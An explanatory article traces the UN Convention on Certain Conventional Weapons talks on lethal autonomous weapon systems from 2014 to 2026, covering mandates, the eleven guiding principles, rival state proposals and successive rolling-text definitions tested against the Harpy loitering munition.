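# The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2014 to 2026

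## What is the CCW, and how did it take up autonomous weapons?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The talks began as informal meetings and grew into a standing expert group that is discussing draft rules, but they have not yet produced a treaty. Much of this history follows from the convention's design, and some from wording the parties chose in November 2013.

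### A framework and its protocols

The main text of the CCW contains general provisions on joining, reviewing and amending the treaty, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. Eighty-five states took part in the UN conference that negotiated it in 1979 and 1980. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), they ran out of time to address several weapons, including fuel-air explosives and flechettes (small metal darts), and many delegations expected to return to these through the treaty's review article. The parties have since rewritten the protocol on mines and added two more, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. They have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

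| Protocol | Adopted | Main rule | States that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II (amended) | 1980, rewritten 1996 | Restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Bans attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Requires clearance of unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

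The CCW has 128 High Contracting Parties, as the treaty calls its members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). Iran and North Korea are not members, and Egypt signed in 1981 but never ratified.

Protocol IV matters most to the debate over autonomous weapons. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* presents it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it, and campaigners later asked states to do the same for autonomous weapons.

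### From a mandate to a binding rule

Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol on a new kind of weapon. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. In practice, the parties have tended to work through their own regular meetings. They start by agreeing on a mandate, which sets what an expert group may do, how many days it may meet and when its work must end. The group meets in Geneva and tries to adopt a report. The parties then decide, at an annual meeting or at the Review Conference they hold about every five years, whether to drop the subject, extend the talks or negotiate a protocol. They adopted Protocol V after two years of expert work.

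Even an adopted protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The treaty text in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), requires a state to accept at least two protocols when it joins and lets it choose whether to accept the rest. A new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state has consented. Twenty-nine of the 128 parties have still not joined Protocol V.

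The parties take these decisions by consensus, without a vote or a formal objection, so a single party can stop any of them. Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus", but it requires new protocols to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The 1980 conference adopted the convention by consensus, according to a historical note from a 1988 collection of treaties that the website lagen.nu reproduces. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only requires the conference to take decisions "in accordance with Article 8". The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* gives the accepted reading that all parties must agree to a new protocol.

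The parties wrote a consensus requirement into the mandate of the expert group on LAWS and have since repeated it. The United Nations report on the group's 2018 session quotes the instruction that it "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", and the United Nations (2025) record of that year's meeting of the parties has the same clause in the mandate then in force. This express requirement is a firmer basis for consensus than exists for a new protocol, where consensus is a practice that a treaty clause has made into something like a rule.

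Observers can speak at meetings but have no part in decisions. Under the 2006 draft rules, states outside the treaty, UN bodies and the ICRC may follow the deliberations, including those of subsidiary bodies. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may attend public meetings and submit papers, and may address the plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the plenary approves. When a new protocol is under consideration, however, Article 8 allows all states represented at the conference to participate fully, including those outside the treaty. NGO access depends on the parties' goodwill. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with new restrictions on observers, so the parties held their annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

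### The weapons and the law that already applies

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and launch it, but nobody selects the individual radar. The manufacturer describes the Harpy as fully autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as reported buyers. UNODA dates the first loitering munition to the 1980s.

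International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack with a Harpy as it does to any other attack. Three of its rules come up constantly in the talks, and all three appear in the CCW's own protocol on mines. Distinction forbids directing a weapon at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires all feasible steps to protect civilians, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time.

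A sensor that matches emissions against stored signatures may be able to distinguish an air-defence radar, which is normally a lawful target, from a civilian airport's radar, which normally is not. But it does not detect the block of flats next to the air-defence radar. Whoever decides where the weapon may search, and for how long, has to consider the flats beforehand, and the longer the search lasts, the less that person knows about what the weapon will encounter.

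The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) summarises a March 2016 meeting at which experts from twenty states discussed this problem. One speaker said that predictability was the key to lawful use, and that existing systems stay predictable because their users limit the task and the setting. Another described C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. It detects, tracks and fires on its own, but a commander decides when to switch it on, watches it while it runs and can switch it off. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths.

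C-RAM is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's working definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Some participants found this too broad a basis for regulation because it includes systems that states regard as lawful. Another defended it, arguing that studying existing weapons is the only way to find out which limits keep them lawful. UNODA counts even landmines among weapons with autonomous functions because, once armed, they need only a trigger. The choice of definition matters because a broad one brings equipment that armies already own into the discussion, while a narrow one may not cover any existing weapons.

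### How the subject reached Geneva

No government or NGO mentioned autonomous weapons at the 2011 Review Conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing against what they called killer robots. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems the same year. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, completed a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" for the UN Human Rights Council. UNODA credits him with first raising the alarm.

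By that autumn the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 44 member organisations in 22 countries. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (2013), the campaign's coordinator, Wareham, asked the CCW parties for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Arguments against a ban were already circulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) lists them: research might yield weapons that comply with the law better than today's, civilian technology would spread regardless, rival powers would not sign, and nobody could enforce a rule built on a term as vague as "fully autonomous". Supporters of a ban answered that sceptics had said much the same about blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, all of which treaties now restrict. That reply is stronger against the claim that bans are futile than against the objection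 about vagueness, because a laser designed to blind is easier to describe than a degree of independence from a human operator.

France chaired the parties' meeting in November 2013, and on the 11th its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013), written for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes the negotiations. At India's request, the parties added a phrase tying the talks to the convention's "objectives and purposes". Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" alongside "emerging", which also failed. The parties still adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November, with the meeting extended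 to four days. Austria and Brazil said that other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, should remain free to act.

The word "emerging" appears in every later mandate and in the expert group's official name. The Congressional Research Service notes that the CCW talks exclude existing weapons systems, which is why the parties treat any ban as pre-emptive. The Harpy is hard to reconcile with this approach, because some analysts count it as a LAWS and several armies have reportedly already bought it.

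### Three informal meetings, 2014 to 2016

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014, and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 87 states at the first meeting, 90 at the second and 94 at the third. None of the meetings had the power to adopt rules, and states did not have to endorse any outcome. The mandates for the 2014 and 2015 meetings provided for discussion and a report by the chair. The 2015 report was to be submitted "under his or her own responsibility", according to the mandate text reproduced by Reaching Critical Will.

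The 2014 meeting covered technical, legal, military and ethical questions. France and the United States considered it too early to define the weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Delegations found more common ground on "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack. NGOs had brought this idea to the CCW the previous November, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, urged states to keep "meaningful human deliberation and control over the use of violence". Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) described it as the main point of agreement at the May 2014 meeting, and the chair's report recorded that many delegations thought the notion could be useful. Reaching Critical Will favours a ban and had reason to welcome this, but its reading is credible because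 the ICRC, two years later, also reported broad agreement that humans must keep control.

States could endorse human control without saying which weapons they had in mind or whether they wanted a treaty. This made the idea attractive, but it also limited the value of their agreement. By 2016, the ICRC observed, governments' experts were speaking variously of "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, with much less clarity about its type and degree. A commander who switches on C-RAM for an hour and an operator who approves each shot both exercise some control, and agreeing that control matters does not settle which kind the law should require.

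Biontino prepared for the 2015 meeting with a "food-for-thought" paper, and the speakers who briefed delegates included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the weapons analyst Paul Scharre. The Carnegie Council judged the meeting productive and lists sessions on technology, the characteristics of LAWS, challenges to IHL and transparency. *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), written by two participants for Just Security, found that a list of open issues drawn up after the first meeting still applied to the third. The list covered definitions, human control, accountability, and weapons reviews, which are the legal checks that states make before they adopt a new weapon.

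The third meeting's mandate let the experts, for the first time, "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" (UNODA, 2016), and they used it to propose a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Acheson (2016) welcomed the step but complained that the group would only have to "explore and agree on" possible recommendations. The campaign wanted far more, and at the preparatory session that August, Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a ban in the form of a new Protocol VI.

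### The Fifth Review Conference

The parties met from 12 to 16 December 2016 under Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), they welcomed the three informal meetings and took note of the chairs' reports, which did not amount to endorsing them. Decision 1 established the GGE, open to all parties, "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", a phrase India had used in 2013. It did not instruct the group to negotiate a protocol. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and asked for a report by the end of that year. The first week would take place in April if the parties met the financial conditions by 1 March, and otherwise in August. The second was fixed for November.

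## What did the expert group agree from 2017 to 2023?

The GGE held its first session in November 2017. The parties had deliberately kept its mandate broad because they still saw the problem so differently, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Its members then spent four years arguing over whether to build rules on them.

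### The eleven guiding principles

In 2018 the group listed ten "possible guiding principles", drawn from points on which delegations already agreed. The following year it had only seven days of formal meetings, three fewer than before, and its chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions. The members removed the word "possible" and added principle (c), on human-machine interaction, which the ICRC (2019) welcomed. In November 2019 the parties adopted the whole list and annexed it to their final report.

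| | Content, in short |
|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS |
| (b) | Humans remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use; its extent depends on the context and the weapon |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control |
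| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances |
| (f) | States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists |
| (g) | Risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL |
| (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human |
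| (j) | Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework and seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns |

Principles (a) and (e) largely restate existing law. Principle (e) covers weapons reviews, which Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires of states that have joined the protocol. Principle (c) was newer. Interaction can take place at any stage of a weapon's life, so both the engineer who loads radar signatures into a Harpy and the officer who decides where it will search interact with it. The group could not agree on how much interaction the law requires at each stage.

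The list also contains no definition of LAWS and no prohibition. Delegations broadly agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and accepted that no clear line separates semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. But at a session in August 2019, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, since many existing weapons have it. India suggested focusing instead on weapons that can learn or redefine their own mission, but Costa Rica and Peru considered this too narrow.

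The principles also do not require "human control" over each weapon. Most states preferred that term, but Australia and the United States objected that people could interpret "control" in different ways. The United States wanted "human judgement", the term in its own military directive. States including Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom proposed other terms, such as "human supervision" and "human involvement". The group's earlier reports had used "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, but the group removed it from the 2019 report at US insistence.

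States with opposed aims could accept the principles because each could draw its own conclusion from them. All agreed that IHL applies, but Russia inferred that no new rules were necessary, while supporters of a treaty thought IHL still needed to be spelled out for machines. Principle (h) suited Russia and the United States, which argued that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely. Principle (b) suited Brazil, which feared that such weapons would dilute accountability. In the opening sentence, the group also affirmed the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which protected every state's position in later talks.

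The principles are not legally binding, though a state that ignored principle (a) might well breach the treaties and customary rules behind it. France and Germany presented the list as a "political declaration" through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. Article 36 (2019), a British NGO named after the clause on weapons reviews, criticised this relabelling and pointed out that the list had gained only one paragraph since 2018.

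### The chair's plan for 2021

In 2019 the parties also widened the group's mandate to let it consider, clarify and possibly develop "the normative and operational framework", the rules and practices that govern these weapons. This mandate expired in 2021, the year of the Sixth Review Conference. After the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted meetings for more than a year, the group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year.

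In 2021 the chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, tried to turn this work into recommendations, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of that year. His paper took up a French-German idea of banning "fully autonomous" weapons and regulating "partially autonomous" ones. Several delegations doubted that a law could distinguish between weapons by their level of autonomy. They increasingly supported the broader two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Most wanted the rules to depend on how armies use a weapon, and agreement seemed near on prohibiting weapons that no one could use in compliance with IHL. Proposals to ban "inherently unpredictable" weapons, or those without "meaningful human control", went further and remained disputed.

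Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference record the group's progress in a political declaration and adopt a mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (Stop Killer Robots, 2021) gives the key phrase as "negotiate an instrument", and neither version includes the words "legally binding".

Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. So did the African Group and a cross-regional group of eleven states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. The ICRC had backed binding rules that May. The United States replied that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. It favoured a code of conduct and, with India and Turkey, called the draft declaration premature. Russia opposed the chair's whole plan and wanted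 to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged, though it could accept a non-binding manual or compendium of existing law.

Pecsteen appealed unsuccessfully for "constructive ambiguity". The group finished on 8 December having agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that "no consensus was reached" on conclusions or recommendations. The material for the declaration became a chair's summary, which carried less weight, and the group recommended no future mandate.

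Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure. Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. In SIPRI's chapter on the following year, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin attributes much of it to Russia, India and Cuba. The US and British delegations mainly resisted a commitment to new law, whereas Russia objected to most of the draft text. Cuba's position is harder to classify because Bruun lists it among the states that recommended a binding instrument.

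### The Sixth Review Conference

The parties met from 13 to 17 December 2021 without a proposal from the expert group, and negotiated a compromise mandate in closed informal consultations. According to *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021), a campaigner's report from the conference, nearly every delegation that spoke about the text on 16 December regretted its lack of ambition. Austria said that the "logic of something being better than nothing is not very convincing" on such an urgent issue. Palestine warned that delay would give weapons developers more time. The United States defended the compromise, describing multilateralism as a willingness to "recognise divergences but stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus".

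InDepthNews' *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* reports that on the last day the Russian delegation answered appeals on several subjects, including landmines and incendiary weapons, by saying "our position has not changed". The parties also disputed the number of days for talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. Most delegations wanted fifteen or twenty, and the parties settled on ten.

The mandate the parties adopted told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The majority had wanted it to negotiate a legally binding instrument, whereas "possible measures" could cover anything from a manual to a protocol. Supporters of a treaty did obtain a reference to "the example of existing protocols", which they could cite when proposing another one. Russia did not get an exact renewal of the 2019 mandate, but Boulanin judges that the parties mainly renewed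 it with minor adjustments.

Sixteen states, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, protested in a joint statement that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". They did not name Russia, but Boulanin reads the statement as condemning Russia's conduct. Human Rights Watch (2021) more broadly blamed "major military powers" for preventing a treaty that a majority wanted.

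### The March 2022 dispute and the rival proposals

The group's next session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion on the first day. The Russian delegation called for a postponement, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument over whether and how to proceed, the group still had not agreed on an agenda. The chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, turned the remaining three days into an informal meeting, where the normal rules of procedure did not apply. This allowed delegations to discuss their proposals, though Russia stayed mostly silent. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group adopted its agenda only on 25 July, when the second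 session began.

The informal format at least allowed work to start on a large set of written proposals. Delegations submitted ten papers in 2022 and another six in 2023, several of them revisions or developments of earlier ones. The main ones were:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI (2022, new version 2023) | Eleven states in 2022, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines; fourteen in 2023 | A binding CCW protocol |
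| Elements for a legally binding instrument (2022) | Chile, Mexico | Binding rules, with constant human supervision |
| Joint working paper (2022) | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Two tiers, with no express call for a treaty |
| Working paper (2022) | China | Two tiers, with no express call for a treaty |
| Principles and good practices (2022) | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States | Voluntary measures to support existing IHL |
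| Draft articles (2023) | The same six states and Poland | Prohibitions and regulations based on IHL |
| Application of international law (2022) | Russia | Existing IHL is sufficient |

The proposals overlapped despite their different titles. Boulanin found that all the 2022 proposals took international humanitarian law as the baseline and treated human decision-making as necessary for compliance and accountability. Even the US delegation said that its good practices were not necessarily incompatible with a two-tier approach.

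States still disagreed about how much each tier should cover. Some wanted the prohibitions only to clarify what IHL already forbids. Others also wanted to address ethics and human rights. Argentina and Palestine, like the ICRC, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would make a drone that hunted for individual soldiers illegal even if its user could show that it distinguished them from civilians. The narrower prohibitions might allow the drone in that case. Under either approach, a Harpy, which attacks radars, would more plausibly fall under the second tier, with limits on where and how long it could search.

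States also disagreed about the legal form any limits should take. The US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function", meaning that the group should first agree on what limits were necessary and then decide whether to put them in a treaty. Supporters of a protocol answered that turning IHL into binding rules on particular weapons was one of the CCW's functions.

At the July session, Damico presented a draft that included limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons and tried to explain what human involvement IHL requires. Russia, sometimes with support from Cuba and India, spent much of the time on procedure, especially the participation of civil society. The group removed most of Damico's language before adopting its report. It kept a reminder that states are responsible for their unlawful acts, including those involving these weapons, and that the humans who plan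 and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The group also recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals, and the parties approved this recommendation in November.

### What the May 2023 report accepted

In 2023 Russia did not block the agenda, and the expert group adopted it at the opening session in March. By then the US-led states had rewritten their good practices as draft articles. The title of the articles used the word "prohibitions" but tied these to IHL. This brought the proposal closer in structure to the two-tier approach, but the US-led states did not accept that new law was necessary.

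The group finished its report at the end of a second session in May. According to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), the meeting was closed to observer states, international organisations and NGOs on the final Friday at Russia's insistence. The conclusions in the United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023) are short but include parts of both tiers.

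For the first tier, the group agreed that states must not use these weapons "if they are incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. The NGO Article 36 called this circular. The criticism is fair, since an attack that breaks IHL is already illegal whatever the weapon. The prohibition includes only what the US-led group and the supporters of a protocol already agreed on, and it omits the wider ban on weapons that target people.

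The second tier contains more new material. States should, where necessary, limit the types of target a system can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. They should also train and instruct its operators. Experts at the ICRC's 2016 meeting had credited limits of this kind with keeping existing weapons predictable, but none of these limits appears in the 2019 principles. The group said only that states "should" adopt them, and left each state to judge when they are necessary.

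The group also agreed that states need to retain control over these weapons to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. The sentence does not use the phrase "human control", which the United States had opposed in 2019, or specify how much control is enough. The group did not adopt a working characterisation of LAWS, and agreed only that any future one should allow for developments in technology. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) dismissed the report as "hollow". That fits the report's treatment of control, but is too harsh on its limits on targets, time and area, which gave later drafters something specific to work with.

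### The mandate of November 2023

The May report left the group's future to the parties' annual meeting from 15 to 17 November 2023. Russia rejected several proposals by the chair, Ambassador Federico Villegas of Argentina, for resolving another procedural dispute, and the parties could not agree to confirm the rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will reported that they conducted the meeting informally and discussed the new mandate only behind closed doors. The public record therefore contains little about who made which concessions.

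The 2023 mandate was stronger than the one from 2021. In the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the parties instructed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United States had objected to the word "instrument" two years earlier, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" met that objection by leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. "Formulate" meant that the group would have to produce a text, although a set of elements is less than a complete treaty, and the mandate also allowed for "other possible measures". The parties gave the group ten days of meetings a year and told it to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, preferably finishing its work before the end of 2025.

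## What does the rolling text say, and how did it change?

The 2023 mandate called for a set of elements. The expert group's next chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wanted delegations to work on a text instead of repeating their positions, so he compiled a draft from the proposals states made at the first session of 2024 and presented it at the second. Delegations called it the rolling text because he revised it after each round of talks. He divided it into "boxes", one for each part of a possible instrument. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025.

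The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could accept a paragraph provisionally and withdraw its support later if it disliked the rest of the package. This made compromise easier during the talks, but any paragraph could still be lost in the final week. Pakistan's delegate warned of this at the end of the March 2026 session, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, which is machine-generated and unofficial. He recalled the last night of the 2023 talks, when delegations deleted "almost everything" from the report at one or two in the morning, and asked the chair to avoid a repeat.

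### The December 2025 version, box by box

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, has five boxes. It is not legally binding, so even "must" and "prohibited" create no new duties. Delegations still argued over this wording because the negotiators of a future treaty would probably start from it. Using "should" for something the law already requires could also make that duty look optional.

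Box I contains the characterisation, a working description of LAWS that the parties could still change or narrow later.

Box II restates existing law, under which the right to choose weapons is not unlimited, IHL applies whatever the technology, and its obligations fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. The box also repeats the Martens clause, a nineteenth-century provision that already appears in the CCW's preamble. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

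Box III begins with three prohibitions on use. The first covers LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Another forbids attacks on civilians. Both repeat rules that apply to every weapon. The remaining one covers LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to cases such as a Harpy sent to search for hours among unknown emitters. But because it refers to IHL, a sceptical state can argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

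Under the next paragraph, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, except the few they need for training and countermeasures. IHL mostly regulates how armies use weapons, so a ban on making and transferring them would add to it. This was also the only paragraph that used "shall", the usual verb in treaties.

Box III then turns to the human role. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that LAWS comply with international law. The phrase combines the American preference for "judgement" with the "control" most states wanted, and "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary with the weapon and the setting. An earlier draft was stricter. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have banned LAWS without such control and judgement. By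 December 2025 "is needed" had replaced the ban, and the measures that give the phrase practical meaning came under "should":

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations"
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- no significant change by the system to its own mission parameters, including through learning during the operation, without human intervention
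- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
- use only within a defined perimeter and against "military objects"

The limits on targets, time and area date from the 2023 report. The measures on learning and deactivation go beyond that report, and no general rule of IHL explicitly requires them.

Box IV covers a weapon's whole life cycle and uses "should" throughout. States should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, reduce bias in data and guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, such as an update that lets a Harpy recognise a new class of emitter. The opening words describe these measures as "in addition to their legal obligations", although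 many states already have a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could become obligations.

Box V returns to "must" for accountability. States must ensure that individuals answer for their use of LAWS, take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. Most of these are duties they already have. The text again uses "should" for providing practical aids, such as interfaces that operators can understand.

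### Four descriptions of the same weapon

The characterisation determines which weapons all these rules would cover. The Harpy is a useful test case because it identifies, selects and engages a radar without an operator.

| Version | Wording that changed | Effect for the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination"; "identify and/or select, and engage" | Covered, and so is a variant that leaves identification to an operator |
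| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination"; "identify, select, and engage" | Covered, but the variant is not |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | As in December |
| September 2026 | "operating together"; "capable of"; "in a way that results in loss of life" | Covered if it can kill; separate sensors that help it may count as part of the system |

The change from "and/or" to "and" narrowed the description. Suppose a manufacturer built a Harpy that could not recognise radars itself, so an operator had to confirm each signal, but the drone still chose which radar to hit and when. The "and/or" wording would include this weapon, but the later versions would not. The December text closed another possible gap by stating that a weapon is not excluded just because a human sets the target's parameters. Without that statement, every Harpy might have been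 exempt, because radar signatures are loaded into it before launch.

"Functionally integrated" concerns which components belong to the weapon system. The international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon system. The chair's June 2026 version kept this test but applied it to the components instead of the whole combination (quoted in Sari's 2026 working paper on target selection).

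The group's final report, adopted on 4 September, dropped it. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In den Bosch told delegations that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged, because in a network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third device may attack, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. A surveillance aircraft that passes a radar's position to a Harpy would probably have failed the old test, because the Harpy can find radars without help. Under the new wording, the aircraft might count as a component, and a state might then have to include it in its legal review of the weapon. Sari's argument is convincing for networks but makes little difference to a Harpy working alone.

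He also thinks "capable of" widens the description, because it could cover equipment merely able to contribute to an attack. But the earlier versions already used "can", which also refers to ability. The description is broader mainly because the new wording combines "capable of" with the looser "operating together".

By contrast, the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" narrows the text's scope. The December text expressly included systems used only to injure people or destroy objects. The United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September shows that the draft referred to force before the group chose loss of life. Greece wanted "lethal force", while a speaker from the University of Nottingham objected to ranking death above injury and damage, since IHL protects civilian objects as well as lives.

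A Harpy that hits a crewed radar clearly fits the final wording. If the radar is unmanned, whether the Harpy fits depends on whether "capable" also applies to the loss of life. If it does, every Harpy qualifies, because its warhead could kill a crew. Otherwise, the same drone could be a LAWS in one attack but not in the next, which would make a legal review before deployment almost impossible. The first reading is more workable, but it leaves unclear whether the C-RAM qualifies, since the gun normally fires at shells, which have no crew.

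### The July draft and the last week

In den Bosch removed the boxes in June and put the text into a draft final report on 7 July. He held three rounds of consultations in August and opened the last session on 31 August. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he warned delegations at the opening that they had the meeting room for only thirty more hours.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the elements in the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urged the parties to preserve them, but it found two serious gaps. One was that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC thought that in almost any realistic battle such weapons would risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and it feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire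 them too. It proposed banning any LAWS triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording similar to treaty definitions of anti-personnel mines.

The other gap concerned which objects LAWS could target. The ICRC wanted to restrict them to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops but not after they get off, and a weapon already launched may not detect the change. The ICRC cited the December text as a precedent, although that text's term, "military objects", was less precise than the ICRC's phrase.

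The chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that morning, he had removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful LAWS because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Cuba, Germany and others regretted its removal. He had also dropped the demand that systems be explainable, but kept the demand that they be predictable, reliable and traceable. He had added the qualifier "as feasible" to the paragraph on human judgement, which Sri Lanka said could turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". Most speakers were still ready to accept the package, though Norway warned that any further weakening would make it hard to support.

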